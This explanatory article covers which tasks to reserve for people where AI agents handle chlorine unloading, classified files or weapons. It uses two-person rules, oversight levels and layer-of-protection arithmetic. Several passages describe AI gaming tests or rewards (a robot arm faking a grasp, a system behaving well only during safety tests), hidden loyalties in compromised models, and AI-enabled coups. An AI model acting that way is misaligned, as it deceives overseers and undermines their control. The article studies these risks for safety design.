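# Limiting which tasks AI systems may do in workplaces with sensitive data, hazardous materials or weapons

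## What it means to reserve a task for people

A reserved task is one that a rule requires a person to perform or decide, even if an AI system could do it. Governments, armed forces and companies write such rules mainly for workplaces where whoever does the work could cause great harm, such as a missile base, a chemical plant or a network that carries classified files. Many of these rules were written for simpler machines than the AI systems they now apply to. Anyone drafting one today has to specify which actions and decisions are reserved for the person, because "a human stays in charge" can describe very different divisions of work, for example in unloading a railway tank car full of chlorine.

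### Unloading a chlorine tank car

Chlorine is toxic and corrosive. Factories use it to make bleach, plastic pipe and medicines, and many receive it by rail as a liquid under pressure. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Emergency Shutdown Systems for Chlorine Transfer* (2007) describes the simplest unloading equipment as hoses and hand-operated valves. Nitrogen or dry air enters the rail car through one hose and pushes liquid chlorine out through another. According to the chlorine industry's handling guide, *Pamphlet 66* (2007), workers first inspect the car and see to the emergency shut-off, then connect the hoses, and finally open the car's valves and pressurise the line.

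Opening the valve is the most important step here because it releases liquid chlorine from a closed steel tank into a hose, which is then all that separates it from the open air. The Association of American Railroads' *Pamphlet 34* (2013) warns that opening valves and fittings always carries some possibility of a leak. Tank cars have an internal valve that shuts when the flow becomes very large, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board considers it unlikely to stop a small or moderate leak from a ruptured hose.

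Existing law already reserves part of the work of unloading tank cars for people. Section 33 of the Government of Canada's *Chlorine Tank Car Unloading Facilities Regulations* requires at least one trained person to be on site for as long as chlorine is leaving the car, but leaves open who or what turns the valve. The American rule, *Tank car unloading* in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers the transfer of cargo between containers during transport. It requires properly instructed employees to do the unloading and makes them responsible for compliance.

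Suppose a plant brings in an AI agent, an AI system that uses tools, accounts or machines to carry out a task over many steps. The plant could divide the work in four ways.

The most cautious option is to have the agent draft the unloading plan. It reads the shipping papers and the inspection record and proposes a sequence, and a trained operator does the rest. Used this way, the agent is a decision-support system, which is software that gathers information, ranks options or makes recommendations while a person formally decides.

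The plant could instead let the agent monitor the transfer and recommend when to open the valve, which stays locked until the operator approves. This puts a human in the loop, meaning the system cannot act without that person, so the valve stays shut if the operator walks away.

With a human on the loop, the agent opens the valve by itself while the operator watches and can stop it. If the operator walks away, the valve still opens. This arrangement can look identical to having a human in the loop on a control-room screen, with the same operator and the same two buttons. The quickest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens when the operator does nothing.

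Finally, the agent may open the valve when nobody can intervene in time, which puts the human out of the loop. This happens, for example, when the control room is unstaffed. It also happens when an operator assigned to supervise the agent gets four seconds' notice of an action that takes a minute to check.

Each of these terms applies to a particular act, so one system may need several of them. Machines already close chlorine valves without human approval. The Chlorine Institute's *Emergency Shut-Off Systems for Bulk Transfer of Chlorine* (2020) recommends automatic shut-off if the tank car moves or the utilities fail. Closing the valve is nearly always the safe action, and waiting for human approval would only prolong the leak. A plant could therefore sensibly keep a person in the loop for opening the valve but let the system close it automatically.

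Gradings of this kind go back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled vehicles and mechanical arms for underwater work. Divers were reaching depths at which the work became too dangerous, and no computer of the time could do it alone, so the question was how people and computers should share control. The study's scale has ten levels. At the lowest, the person does the whole job, and at the highest, the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone. The line between having a person in the loop and having one on the loop falls between levels five and six. At level five the computer carries out its chosen action if the person approves, and at level six it goes ahead unless the person stops it. An experimental arm at the same laboratory could run a stored program to take a nut off a bolt, and the operator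 could take over partway through by pulling on the control stick.

### Access, decision and action

A scale of this sort describes how much authority the computer has, but is less specific about which parts of the job that authority covers. Later researchers, including Sheridan, separately graded the computer's authority to gather information, analyze it, choose an action and carry it out. For someone writing a rule, a coarser division into three parts is usually enough.

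A rule can limit what the AI may access, decide or physically do. Access covers the files it can read and the accounts, networks and rooms it can enter. Decisions include whether a hose is fit for use or whether unloading should start. In a plant, the AI would take physical action through operational technology, the computers and controllers that run equipment such as valves, pumps and breakers.

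Drafters make a mistake when they limit only an AI system's decisions, actions or access and assume that the other two will follow. For example, a plant may require an operator to approve every valve opening but let the agent's account send the "open" command directly. Only the agent's compliance then stops it from opening a valve without approval. The remedy is least privilege, the principle that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. An agent that drafts plans needs no account on the valve controllers. An operator can also keep the action but give up the decision, by turning the valve by hand whenever the agent recommends it.

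Which limit matters most depends on the workplace. With sensitive data, often only access matters, because an agent that has read a secret file can repeat its contents in anything it later writes. At the tank car, reading the pressure gauge harms nobody, but moving the valve is dangerous. With weapons, much of the argument is about who decides.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board compared two accidents, one in which the three parts failed to work together and one in which they succeeded. In August 2002, an unloading hose ruptured at a DPC Enterprises plant in Festus, Missouri. Detectors picked up the gas and operators pressed the emergency button, but the shutdown valves stayed open and 48,000 pounds of chlorine escaped. The company had not maintained or tested the valves adequately. Employees pressed the same button every day when they shut down the transfer system, but nobody required them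 to check that the valves closed. When a hose ruptured at a Honeywell plant in Baton Rouge in August 2005, a detector alerted the control room, an operator closed the valves remotely, and the release lasted less than a minute.

Both plants divided the work in much the same way. Machines were meant to sense the leak and move the valves, and a person could order the shutdown. The people at Festus promptly made the right decision, but it had no effect. Reserving a decision for a person therefore achieves little unless someone also tests the equipment that carries it out.

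### What the three kinds of workplace share

Classified networks, chemical plants and missile bases have little in common technically, but in all of them, anyone allowed in already has most of the power to do harm. In January 1958 an Air Force safety group concluded that anyone who knew a warhead's circuits could set it off, given some equipment, a little time and the intent. The main protection was the physical guard around the weapon, which did not protect against people the guards let through.

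Pedersen (2017), in *Two-Person Control*, a history written at Sandia National Laboratories, collects more recent cases, including two in which the men responsible already had access through their work. Terry Childs, a network administrator for San Francisco, was the only person who controlled access to the city's computer network, and in 2008 he locked the city out of it for weeks. In January 2009 a researcher left Canada's National Microbiology Laboratory with 22 vials from its Ebola work. The laboratory did not notice for almost four months, until American customs officers found the vials in the boot of his car.

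These workplaces also all involve acts that nobody can undo, such as releasing chlorine over a town, publishing a secret or launching a missile. In most offices an employer can find a mistake afterwards and correct it, but here much of the control has to come before the act. Employers and governments therefore vet people closely before granting them entry.

Workplaces vet the people who do reserved tasks, require them to be licensed or certified, and have them work in pairs when the work is most dangerous. The American military's reliability programme for chemical weapons, as Pedersen describes it, requires emotional and mental stability, trustworthiness, physical competence and adequate training. Vetting has a mixed record. Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist whom the FBI suspected of the 2001 anthrax mailings, had passed a reliability programme. It is also hard to see how to apply such checks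 to an AI agent, which has no criminal record, finances or medical history to examine. An employer can test an agent's behaviour, but these programmes rely on a different kind of evidence.

### The two-person rule

A two-person rule is the safeguard for when vetting fails. It requires two authorised people to be present for an action or in an area, each able to detect a wrong act by the other. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) states that the aim is to prevent a lone person from doing anything wrong or unauthorised to a nuclear weapon. It allows an exception for emergencies that immediately threaten people or the weapon's security, but war exercises do not count as emergencies. Hardware can also enforce the rule. In American missile silos, the two launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in the time allowed (Wellerstein, *Two-man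 rule*, 2018).

The requirement that each person be able to detect a wrong act is easy to overlook. A second person who does not understand the work can watch it but cannot catch errors. Pedersen found that a 1979 Navy-sponsored report listed a two-man rule without this condition, whereas later Air Force instructions require both people to know the task and be able to quickly recognise an incorrect step. The condition also matters for any proposal to let an AI system fill one of the two places. Two copies of the same model would probably miss the same errors, and a person who cannot follow the work of the AI agent they are paired with does not meet the condition either.

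Pedersen traces the two-person rule, which most people associate with nuclear weapons, to the protection of money. In 1855 a railway company carried gold from London towards Paris in safes with two locks, and kept the keys off the train so that nobody could open a safe on the way. Thieves still stole the gold, using wax impressions of the keys. An insider at the company supplied one impression, and the thief Edward Ager secretly made the other from a key that an employee kept in an unlocked cupboard. In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association recommended that two people be present whenever a vault was opened or closed, chiefly to protect safe-deposit companies from lawsuits. By 1914 an Illinois company could tell the courts that it ordinarily used boxes that opened only with both the customer's key and its own.

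It is less clear how the idea reached nuclear weapons. Pedersen theorizes that other industries copied the banks. The earliest nuclear document he found dates from June 1962, but the idea was in circulation before then. *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958), a memorandum for the Air Force think tank RAND, proposed locks on the weapons themselves. In a later recollection quoted in Isegoria's blog post *Nuclear Explosion*, Iklé says his study also called for two people always to be in charge of critical controls, because a single airman might have had access to a weapon and could have set it off alone. That risk was reason enough to propose the rule without copying the banks.

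The rule guards against one bad actor, but it is known to do little against two. In December 2004, a gang in Northern Ireland stole £26.5 million from the Northern Bank by taking hostages from the households of two officials who held vault keys and forcing the men to empty the vault.

### When the second party is a machine

An AI system that proposes and a person who approves are less like a pair than they seem, because approving something is easier than working it out. Pedersen describes an experimental system for computer administrators that addressed this problem. It required a second administrator to make the same change separately instead of just approving a colleague's, and it rejected any change that only one of them had made.

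People who supervise machines rarely work under such a strict design. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator, who is usually still responsible for abnormal conditions. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, writing about military networks, list decision biases among ten challenges for people who supervise automated systems. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output and miss what it does not flag, matters most for reserved tasks. At the tank car, it would lead an operator to approve the opening because the agent reported a sound hose, and to overlook a frayed one that the agent had not mentioned.

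For this reason, many proposals call for meaningful human control rather than just an approval button. This means that a person has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, and is accountable for it. An operator who has a human-in-the-loop screen but cannot see the hose lacks the necessary information.

Pressure to reduce human checks goes back decades. According to a 1992 notice from the Research and Special Programs Administration, which then regulated the transport of hazardous materials in the United States, The Fertilizer Institute and two other commenters asked to use sensors, alarms and video cameras to satisfy the requirement that a person attend the unloading of a tank car. The equipment could watch and raise an alarm, but people would still have done the rest of the job because no machine could do it.

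As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and a day's work can contain hundreds of steps. An employer who requires approval for each step loses much of the time the agent saves. An employer who requires only one approval at the end is asking a person to judge in minutes work that would have taken them a day to do. Tasks that people once kept because no machine could do them will increasingly stay with people only if a rule reserves them, and the rule will have to name the steps it covers.

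## Why people propose such limits, and the case against them

Reserving a task for people when an AI system could do it takes extra time and money, so anyone who proposes such a limit needs a reason. People usually give one of four. The first is that AI may fail, or pursue the wrong goal, where a mistake would be catastrophic. The second is that a person must be accountable for grave decisions. The third is that staff who can refuse an order restrain whoever gives it. The fourth is that work is valuable to the people who do it. Anyone drafting a limit should know which reason it is based on, because the four reasons apply to different tasks and stop applying under different conditions.

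### Mistakes that nobody can undo

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argued that companies should not be able to deploy AI in high-risk settings until someone has conclusively demonstrated its safety. They would keep AI out of places where shutting it down would be very disruptive or impossible, such as critical infrastructure. They would also have AI systems refuse open-ended tasks that involve a lot of contact with the real world, such as "make as much money as possible".

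They set the bar this high because a system can pass its tests and still be unsafe. Designers can rarely specify everything they want, so they train a system on a measurable substitute. In one experiment the paper describes, researchers trained a robot arm to grasp a ball and judged its success through a camera. The arm learned to place its hand between the ball and the lens, which looked like a grasp. Similarly, if a chlorine plant scored its unloading agent on how seldom the gas alarm sounded, the agent might learn to avoid setting off the alarm rather than to prevent leaks. Hendrycks and colleagues also feared that an advanced system might recognise a safety test, behave well during it and pursue other goals afterwards. They compared this to Volkswagen, whose engine software lowered emissions only under laboratory conditions.

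Their advice on decisions was milder. They recommended that people stay involved in key decisions to double-check anything irreversible, and that nuclear-armed countries keep making clear that a human must always decide on a launch. The safety argument can therefore support either a rule that bans AI from a workplace or one that allows it but requires a person to approve certain actions.

A ban that lasts until AI is safe needs some agreement about what counts as proof. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, relies on safety cases, which the British Ministry of Defence defines as structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Each argument covers one use, so a plant might show that an agent is safe for drafting unloading plans without showing that it is safe for opening valves. The standard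 is also lower than the one Hendrycks and colleagues set, since DeepMind aims to show that the risk of misuse is tolerably low. The lower standard seems more workable, because if an agent can recognise a test, no test of its behaviour is likely to be conclusive, and a ban that requires conclusive proof may never end.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts and found mixed views of prohibitions. It asked them whether each of 27 measures that developers of general-purpose AI might take would effectively reduce four kinds of risk. For disruptions of critical sectors, 60.5% agreed strongly or somewhat that "prohibiting high-stakes applications" would work. The figure was 55.3% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 46.1% for damage to democratic processes and 40.8% for harmful bias and discrimination.

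On chemical and nuclear risks, about a third of the experts agreed strongly, slightly more than in any other area, yet only three of the 27 measures drew less agreement overall. Reporting incidents and sharing security information drew 91% agreement. At least 91% of the experts considered each measure technically feasible, including a prohibition. They mostly doubted how much good a prohibition would do.

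These are small numbers (55.3% is 42 people), and only six of the 76 experts came from industry. Uuk and colleagues also assumed that the law would require each measure and that competent regulators would oversee it, which makes all of them look better. And they asked about steps for AI developers, whereas a rule that reserves a task for people usually binds the employer. The survey is modest evidence that specialists in 2024 had more faith in outside scrutiny than in bans, but it is little help in deciding whether a person should do a particular task, such as opening a valve.

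The MIT AI Risk Initiative's 2026 study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, found that experts expected weapons and cyberattacks to be among the five main sources of severe harm over the next five years. They considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors. They gave many of the risks a probability of catastrophe above 10%, and Thompson, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that risks at that level would be considered intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. These concerns explain why people keep proposing prohibitions, though they don't show that prohibitions work.

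### Someone to answer for the decision

Even if an AI system made fewer mistakes than any person, it would still be unclear who should answer for them. After a wrongful killing, a court or a commander wants someone who can explain the decision and be punished for it. People who expect to be held to account have a reason to take care. Software can't be imprisoned, and although its developer can answer for a defective product, the developer didn't make the decision to open a particular valve. Experts in the MIT AI Risk Initiative study gave primary responsibility for AI risks to developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies, nearly all of which work far from the sites where such decisions are made.

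On this view, a rule should reserve the decision for a person and can leave most other tasks to machines. An AI system may gather the facts and recommend a course of action, and a machine may carry out the decision, as long as an identifiable person makes it. Better AI does not weaken this argument. It is strongest for decisions to kill, and the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

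The accountability argument has two weaknesses. First, organisations already answer for their machines. If an automatic shut-off fails, regulators can fine the company and victims can sue it, even though no person decided that the valve should stick. That may be enough for most industrial harm, so the argument is strongest where fining an employer would be a poor response, as with a deliberate killing. Second, a rule can make someone take the blame without giving that person any control. An operator with four seconds' notice of an act that takes a minute to check will be blamed for it, while the managers who set up the arrangement escape blame. Meaningful human control therefore requires more than a person who answers for the outcome.

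### Staff who can refuse an order

The arguments from safety and accountability both treat the person as a guard against bad decisions by the machine. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, focuses more on bad decisions by the people in charge. It points out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and a wider workforce, which spreads power through a society because an order needs many people to go along with it. Advanced AI could replace those people with systems loyal to one leader. The leader would then not need to win over officers. Strikes would lose their force because AI could do the strikers' work, and the leader could eventually replace even loyal accomplices.

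Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which this could happen without a conspiracy. During a confrontation with a rival power, military officials buy robots to replace soldiers, and the head of state presses for systems that obey the commander-in-chief. Under pressure to deploy quickly, the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but give no clear guidance on which comes first. The robots will then carry out some illegal orders without malfunctioning, and making them more obedient would make the problem worse. The researchers stress that the danger depends on AI far more capable than what existed when they wrote in April 2025.

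Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a later set of proposals, makes the argument mainly with a more recent example from South Korea, where various commanders refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis. The author thinks these refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe. Officials can also stall, and the ordinary friction of a large bureaucracy limits what any leader can impose.

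South Korea is a single case, and nobody can know what would have followed if the commanders had obeyed. The check is also unreliable. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. But the check may still be worth keeping if nothing has replaced it.

Most of the remedies in the two Forethought publications do not reserve whole jobs for people. They include limiting how much autonomous force one person can command, requiring several people to authorise its use, and buying military AI from more than one supplier. Another is to train government AI to follow the law rather than just its instructions. An AI system that refused unlawful orders would itself provide the missing refusal, although the author concedes that nobody has settled which laws it should follow or how it should judge doubtful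 cases.

When a government reserves tasks for people for this reason, the number of people matters more than it does when the aim is safety. One careful approver may be enough to catch an agent's mistake, but a leader who needs only one approver can choose a loyal one. Checking a leader's power takes many people, in separate posts, doing work the leader depends on. Some of that work, such as looking up where a government critic lives, looks harmless when each task is seen on its own.

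### Work that people value

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made a different case for limits in an essay of August 2026. He expects people to "set aside certain things for only people to do" (quoted in The National, 2026), a domain he calls "Human Reserved". Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* reports that he compares it to nature reserves, which a society could develop, but only by destroying something worth preserving. According to ThePrint, his reasons are that replacing some workers would cause severe economic disruption and that some jobs have a human quality that technology should not replace.

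The two reasons lead to different kinds of protection. Gates told Axios that people would do some jobs "forever", and named childcare and jury service as clearly better suited to humans. Other protection would be temporary, for workers who cannot realistically start a new career, such as older factory workers. He would not completely ban AI from education or health care, where a rule might protect the profession while its members use AI to do more. He could imagine reserving 40% of jobs at first "in a very extreme form", but found even that figure hard to reach.

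Reports differ on how Gates would enforce this. *Bill Gates proposes ‘Human Reserved’ jobs and a tax on AI tokens* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes taxes on robots and on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, rather than prohibition. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026) lists both bans and taxes among his solutions. A tax would make automation more expensive without forbidding it, so it could slow job losses but could not guarantee that a person makes any particular decision.

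The argument from the value of work picks out different tasks from the other three because it protects jobs, while they protect acts or decisions. At the chlorine plant, the safety argument would reserve the opening of the valve for a person, and one trained operator would be enough. The argument from the value of work would depend on how many people the plant employs and whether they could find other work. It would allow an AI system to tell them when to open the valve, as long as they all kept their jobs. The safety argument would give little reason to reserve childcare or jury service, which could not release a toxic cloud. The two arguments can also conflict. Engineers developed undersea manipulators partly because diving had become too dangerous, and a rule that protected divers' jobs would have kept them working at dangerous depths.

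Gates seems to treat human control over lethal decisions and the loss of jobs as separate questions. GeekWire lists among his worries that AI could let governments kill without humans involved in the decision, and lists job losses separately. A drafter who wants to protect jobs in a dangerous workplace would do well to write a second rule for that purpose, because an employer could meet a combined rule by keeping its staff while letting AI make the decisions.

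### When the AI is better at the job

One argument against reserving tasks for people is that AI now outperforms them at some high-stakes judgements. The clearest evidence comes from medicine, where King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, the 21 physicians in the comparison got 19.9% right, but they were all generalists and had to work without search engines, colleagues or textbooks.

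If a similar gap held in ordinary practice, against doctors with their usual aids, safety could not justify a rule that reserved diagnosis for doctors working without AI. But diagnosis is unusually easy to score, because researchers can collect hundreds of patients whose illness is already known. There is no comparable record of nuclear launch decisions. Average accuracy is also weak evidence of how bad the worst error could be, which is what matters most at a missile base or a chemical plant. If every plant used the same model, they could all make that error.

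One compromise is for the AI to advise and a person to decide. This helps only if the person can tell when the advice is wrong, and human reviewers often miss errors. They may also overrule correct advice. A fair test therefore has to compare the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The arguments from accountability and refusal still apply if the AI alone does best, but their supporters then have to say how many more mistakes they would accept.

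### Speed and rivals

Human approval takes time, and an employer or army that waits for it may lose to one that does not. Hendrycks and colleagues treat this competitive pressure as a danger in itself. They argue that companies hand tasks to AI because their rivals have, business then moves too fast for people to follow, and this becomes a reason to hand over more. A company that holds back alone will suffer for it, which is an argument for a law that binds its competitors too.

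A national law does not bind foreign competitors, and Axios lists this among the practical questions that Gates's proposal raises. The later Forethought proposals acknowledge in a footnote that some of the rules may slow adoption, and that protecting a democracy matters only if it survives foreign competition. They therefore favor safeguards that give up little capability. Hendrycks and colleagues hope international coordination will let countries keep high safety standards with less fear that others will undercut them.

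How much a limit slows work depends on the act. A narrow rule can avoid most of the delay, as when a plant allows only a person to open a chlorine valve but lets a machine close it. The difficult cases are acts that are both urgent and irreversible, such as firing at what appears to be an incoming missile. Waiting for a person to decide could get the defenders killed, but firing immediately could bring down an airliner.

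### Models that anyone can download

A developer that runs its own model can limit who uses it. Google DeepMind's approach, for example, includes restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted users and uses. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, has no such control, because users can run the model on their own machines and train away its refusals. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest making cloud companies liable for the agents that run on their hardware, but this would not cover a model running on a user's own computer.

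The objection is serious for prohibitions that developers are supposed to enforce, such as those in the survey by Uuk and colleagues, but less serious for workplace rules. A chemical plant has an address, a responsible company and valves that an inspector can test. Whichever model the plant uses, the agent cannot open a valve if its account has no access to the valve controller. Such a rule would not stop a criminal from using a downloaded model to attack the plant from outside, so the plant also needs ordinary security.

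Cheating on these limits is harder to detect when the employer does it. If an operator approves whatever the agent recommends, the records look the same as if the operator had thought about each case. This problem exists with both open and closed models.

### People are insiders too

Reserving a task for people also means giving them access, and some will abuse it or make mistakes, as the San Francisco network administrator and the Canadian laboratory researcher did. An AI agent has no debts or grudges, and a site that needs fewer workers has fewer people to vet.

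But an AI agent can be an insider threat too. Davidson and colleagues warn that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and that an entire AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems. Copies of a compromised model would share the defect wherever they ran. Replacing people with AI therefore trades frequent, mostly separate human failures for ones that may be rarer but more widespread. No one yet has the data to say which is worse for a given plant or network.

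A site can reduce both risks by giving neither workers nor AI systems enough access to do harm alone. An AI system can watch for a worker who copies too many files, and the system can be required to get a worker's approval before it acts. Some conflict between the arguments would remain, because the freedom that lets an officer refuse an unlawful order also lets a clerk leak a secret. It makes sense to let as few people as possible into an archive of weapon designs, where theft is the main danger, but a police force or an army has a reason to keep many people, since they can refuse unlawful orders.

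## Deciding which tasks to reserve

The drafter has to break each job into tasks before deciding which ones to reserve for people. Unloading a tank car, for example, includes reading shipping papers, inspecting a hose, opening a valve and watching a gauge. An AI system could safely do some of these, so a rule that reserved the whole job for people would be too broad. For each task, the drafter has to ask the same five questions and then work out how much protection a human check would add.

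After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, worked with industry and trade unions to develop guidance on listing tasks. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) advises sites to draw up a timeline of the activity with someone who does it, compare it with the written instructions, and pick out the tasks in which an error could start an accident. One example is opening a hand-operated valve that routes petrol to a tank, since opening the wrong valve sends the petrol to a tank without room for it. The list has to cover maintenance and abnormal operation as well as routine filling.

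Talking to operators may also reveal checks they make out of habit, such as looking at a tank's level from time to time. HSE gives these checks little credit because no procedure requires them. But they catch some errors, and an agent that follows only the written instructions will not perform these checks.

The list should also include decisions by people who never touch the equipment. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) takes this view in a draft of the principles its inspectors use, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). Consultation on the draft ran until 18 September, with the final version due in December, according to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

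### Five questions about each task

Whoever drafts the limits should first ask how bad the worst credible outcome of a task would be. An error in a draft unloading plan may waste an hour of an operator's time, while opening the valve onto a damaged hose can release a cloud of chlorine. Delay can also do harm, so the drafter should ask what happens if nobody does the task in time.

The next consideration is whether anyone can undo the outcome. An operator can reopen a valve that an agent closed by mistake, but nobody can recover gas that the agent released from a tank.

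The drafter then needs to know how long a person would have to intervene, from the first sign of trouble until it is too late to prevent harm. In that time, the person has to notice the sign, work out what is wrong, choose a response and carry it out. HSE advises sites to estimate how long these steps would take inexperienced operators, and experienced ones who have never seen the alarm.

A fourth question is whether someone can check the output before it takes effect. An operator can compare an unloading plan with the shipping papers, but an agent's judgement that an informant is telling the truth is much harder to check.

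The last question is what access the system gets in order to do the task. If an agent that summarises maintenance records has an account that can also send commands to the valve controllers, the worst credible outcome of the task is a chlorine release. Access can therefore change the answer to the first question. Limiting the account to what the task needs (least privilege) is usually cheaper than reserving the task for people.

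*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how people and AI agents should hand work to each other, has a similar list of eleven task characteristics. Three of them, criticality, reversibility and verifiability, match questions above. Two more, the resources a task requires and the amount of sensitive background it involves, cover access. The rest include cost, complexity and how subjective success is, which help in choosing who would do the work well but matter less in deciding what to forbid.

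Their list has no direct equivalent of the time to intervene. It includes a task's duration, but an agent may work on a plant's maintenance schedule for two weeks and then send the one harmful command in a second. In a March 2026 route map for regulating AI in the nuclear industry, ONR (2026) concentrates on two factors, comparing the risk of deploying a system with its level of autonomy and with the consequences of its failure.

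Tomašev and colleagues also propose that if a result would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, whoever delegates the task should keep splitting it until each piece has an output that a person or machine can check. Some pieces may then go to people. This works well for a long analysis but helps less with an act such as opening a valve, which stays irreversible however finely the work around it is divided. Splitting can also hide harm that is visible only in the whole, as when one agent looks up a critic's address, another finds his daily route and a third books a car.

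The same paper gives a practical reason to leave some tasks with people. Where the consequences are serious, monitoring an AI agent closely enough may cost more than having a person do the work.

The table applies the five questions to one task from each kind of workplace.

| Question | Sending a file out of a classified network | Opening the valve on a chlorine tank car | Firing at an aircraft that may be attacking a ship |
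|---|---|---|---|
| Worst credible outcome | An adversary learns a secret that costs lives | Toxic gas reaches the neighbourhood | The crew destroys an airliner, or loses the ship by waiting |
| Can anyone undo it? | No | Not once the gas escapes | No |
| Time to intervene | Often hours before sending, none afterwards | As long as needed before opening, very little after a hose bursts | Perhaps a minute or two |
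| Can someone check first? | Yes, by reading the file | Yes, by inspecting the hose and connections | Only partly |
| Access conferred | Secret files and a route out | The valve controller | A loaded weapon |

Sending the file and opening the valve are fairly easy cases. Neither can be undone, but waiting does little harm and a person can check everything beforehand, so a rule can reserve both decisions for people. The aircraft case is harder because the crew may not have time to find out whether firing or waiting is worse.

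### Adding up the safeguards

The five questions help a drafter pick out the dangerous tasks, but they do not show how much safer a human check makes them. Process engineers estimate this with layer of protection analysis. They choose one accident, estimate how often something happens that could start it, and list the protection layers, meaning the independent safeguards that can each stop the accident alone. They then multiply:

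accidents per year = starting events per year × chance that layer 1 fails × chance that layer 2 fails, and so on for each further layer.

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. HSE therefore accepts a safeguard as a layer only if it is effective, independent and auditable. To be effective, it must detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time. An alarm only detects the danger, so it counts as a layer only together with the operator who hears it and the valve the operator closes. To be independent, a safeguard must share no essential part with the starting event or another layer, although HSE allows some sharing if a detailed analysis supports it. To be auditable, it must be tested regularly and the tests recorded.

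Engineers commonly assume that an operator will fail to take the right action one time in ten. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance on sites where major accidents are possible, gives this as the typical figure for a well-designed system. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, a site may be able to claim one failure in 100, but no better. The fuel storage guidance requires a formal assessment before a site claims anything better than one in ten.

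The operator earns even that credit only if someone is always present to respond, the response is in the written instructions, and the operators have practised it. The alarm must also stand out from the others, and its sensor must be independent of whatever started the problem.

The operator also needs enough time to respond. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (Bridges, 2017) recommends allowing the operator no more than half the time the accident takes to develop. That allowance should be more than five minutes for a response made entirely from the control room and more than ten for one out in the plant. By these figures, if an accident develops in under ten minutes, the operator cannot count as a layer of protection, however well trained.

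Designers can sometimes give operators more time to respond. In one of HSE's worked examples, liquid flows into a 20-metre tank at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. The designer gives the operator five minutes by placing the alarm 20 centimetres below the level at which an automatic system stops the flow.

The one-in-ten figure is a planning convention, and a site has to show that its own operators achieve it. Bridges suggests that this may take one drill per operator per alarm each year, at least at first. The figure also applies to a person who answers an alarm with a rehearsed action. Approving the recommendations of an AI agent that is nearly always right is a different task, so an employer would need to test its reviewers before applying the figure to them.

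### The chlorine example in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an AI agent controls the pressure during unloading, and about once in ten years it misreads the pressure and lets it rise until the hose is in danger of bursting. An automatic shutdown with its own sensor should close the valves first, but fails one time in 100. An operator with a separate gauge and ten minutes to act should also stop the transfer, but fails one time in ten. The expected number of releases is

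0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 a year, or one in 10,000 years.

Now suppose the plant removes the separate gauge, and the operator sees only the agent's display. When the agent misreads the pressure, the display shows a normal reading and the operator has no reason to act. The operator no longer counts as a layer, which leaves

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or one in 1,000 years.

Releases become ten times as frequent, even though the same trained person still has the same stop button. Across 100 such plants, the rate rises from one release a century to one a decade. If the automatic shutdown also took its reading from the agent, no layer of protection would remain, and each plant could average one release every ten years.

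Engineers applied this reasoning long before AI agents existed. If a tank could overflow because its gauge has failed, HSE does not count an alarm triggered by the same gauge as a safeguard. It also does not count a checker who relies on the same faulty information as the person who made the error. For any check, HSE asks why the checker would spot an error that the first person missed. When an operator checks an AI agent's work, the plant's managers should be able to name something the operator can see that the agent cannot, or at least something the operator sees without the agent's help.

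HSE identifies two other weaknesses in human checks that apply equally to approval screens. First, if finishing a step prompts the check, a skipped step never gets checked. Similarly, an operator who sees only the agent's proposals will never be asked about a leak test that the agent failed to propose. Second, people may take less care when they know that someone will check their work. Software does not become complacent, but its buyers might accept a less reliable agent because an operator is there to catch its errors.

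HSE does not count software that only helps the operator as a separate safeguard. It treats reminders and scheduling tools for tank filling as part of the operator's own reliability, and warns sites to look for operators who have come to depend on these tools to know when to act.

The first number in the calculation needs checking as carefully as the others. HSE lets a site assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours only if the site designs and runs it to the standard for safety instruments, however good its record looks. Otherwise, the site must assume at least 0.09 dangerous failures a year for a system that runs all year, which is close to the invented figure of 0.1. An employer whose agent has run for two years without a fault cannot use that record to argue for a much lower figure.

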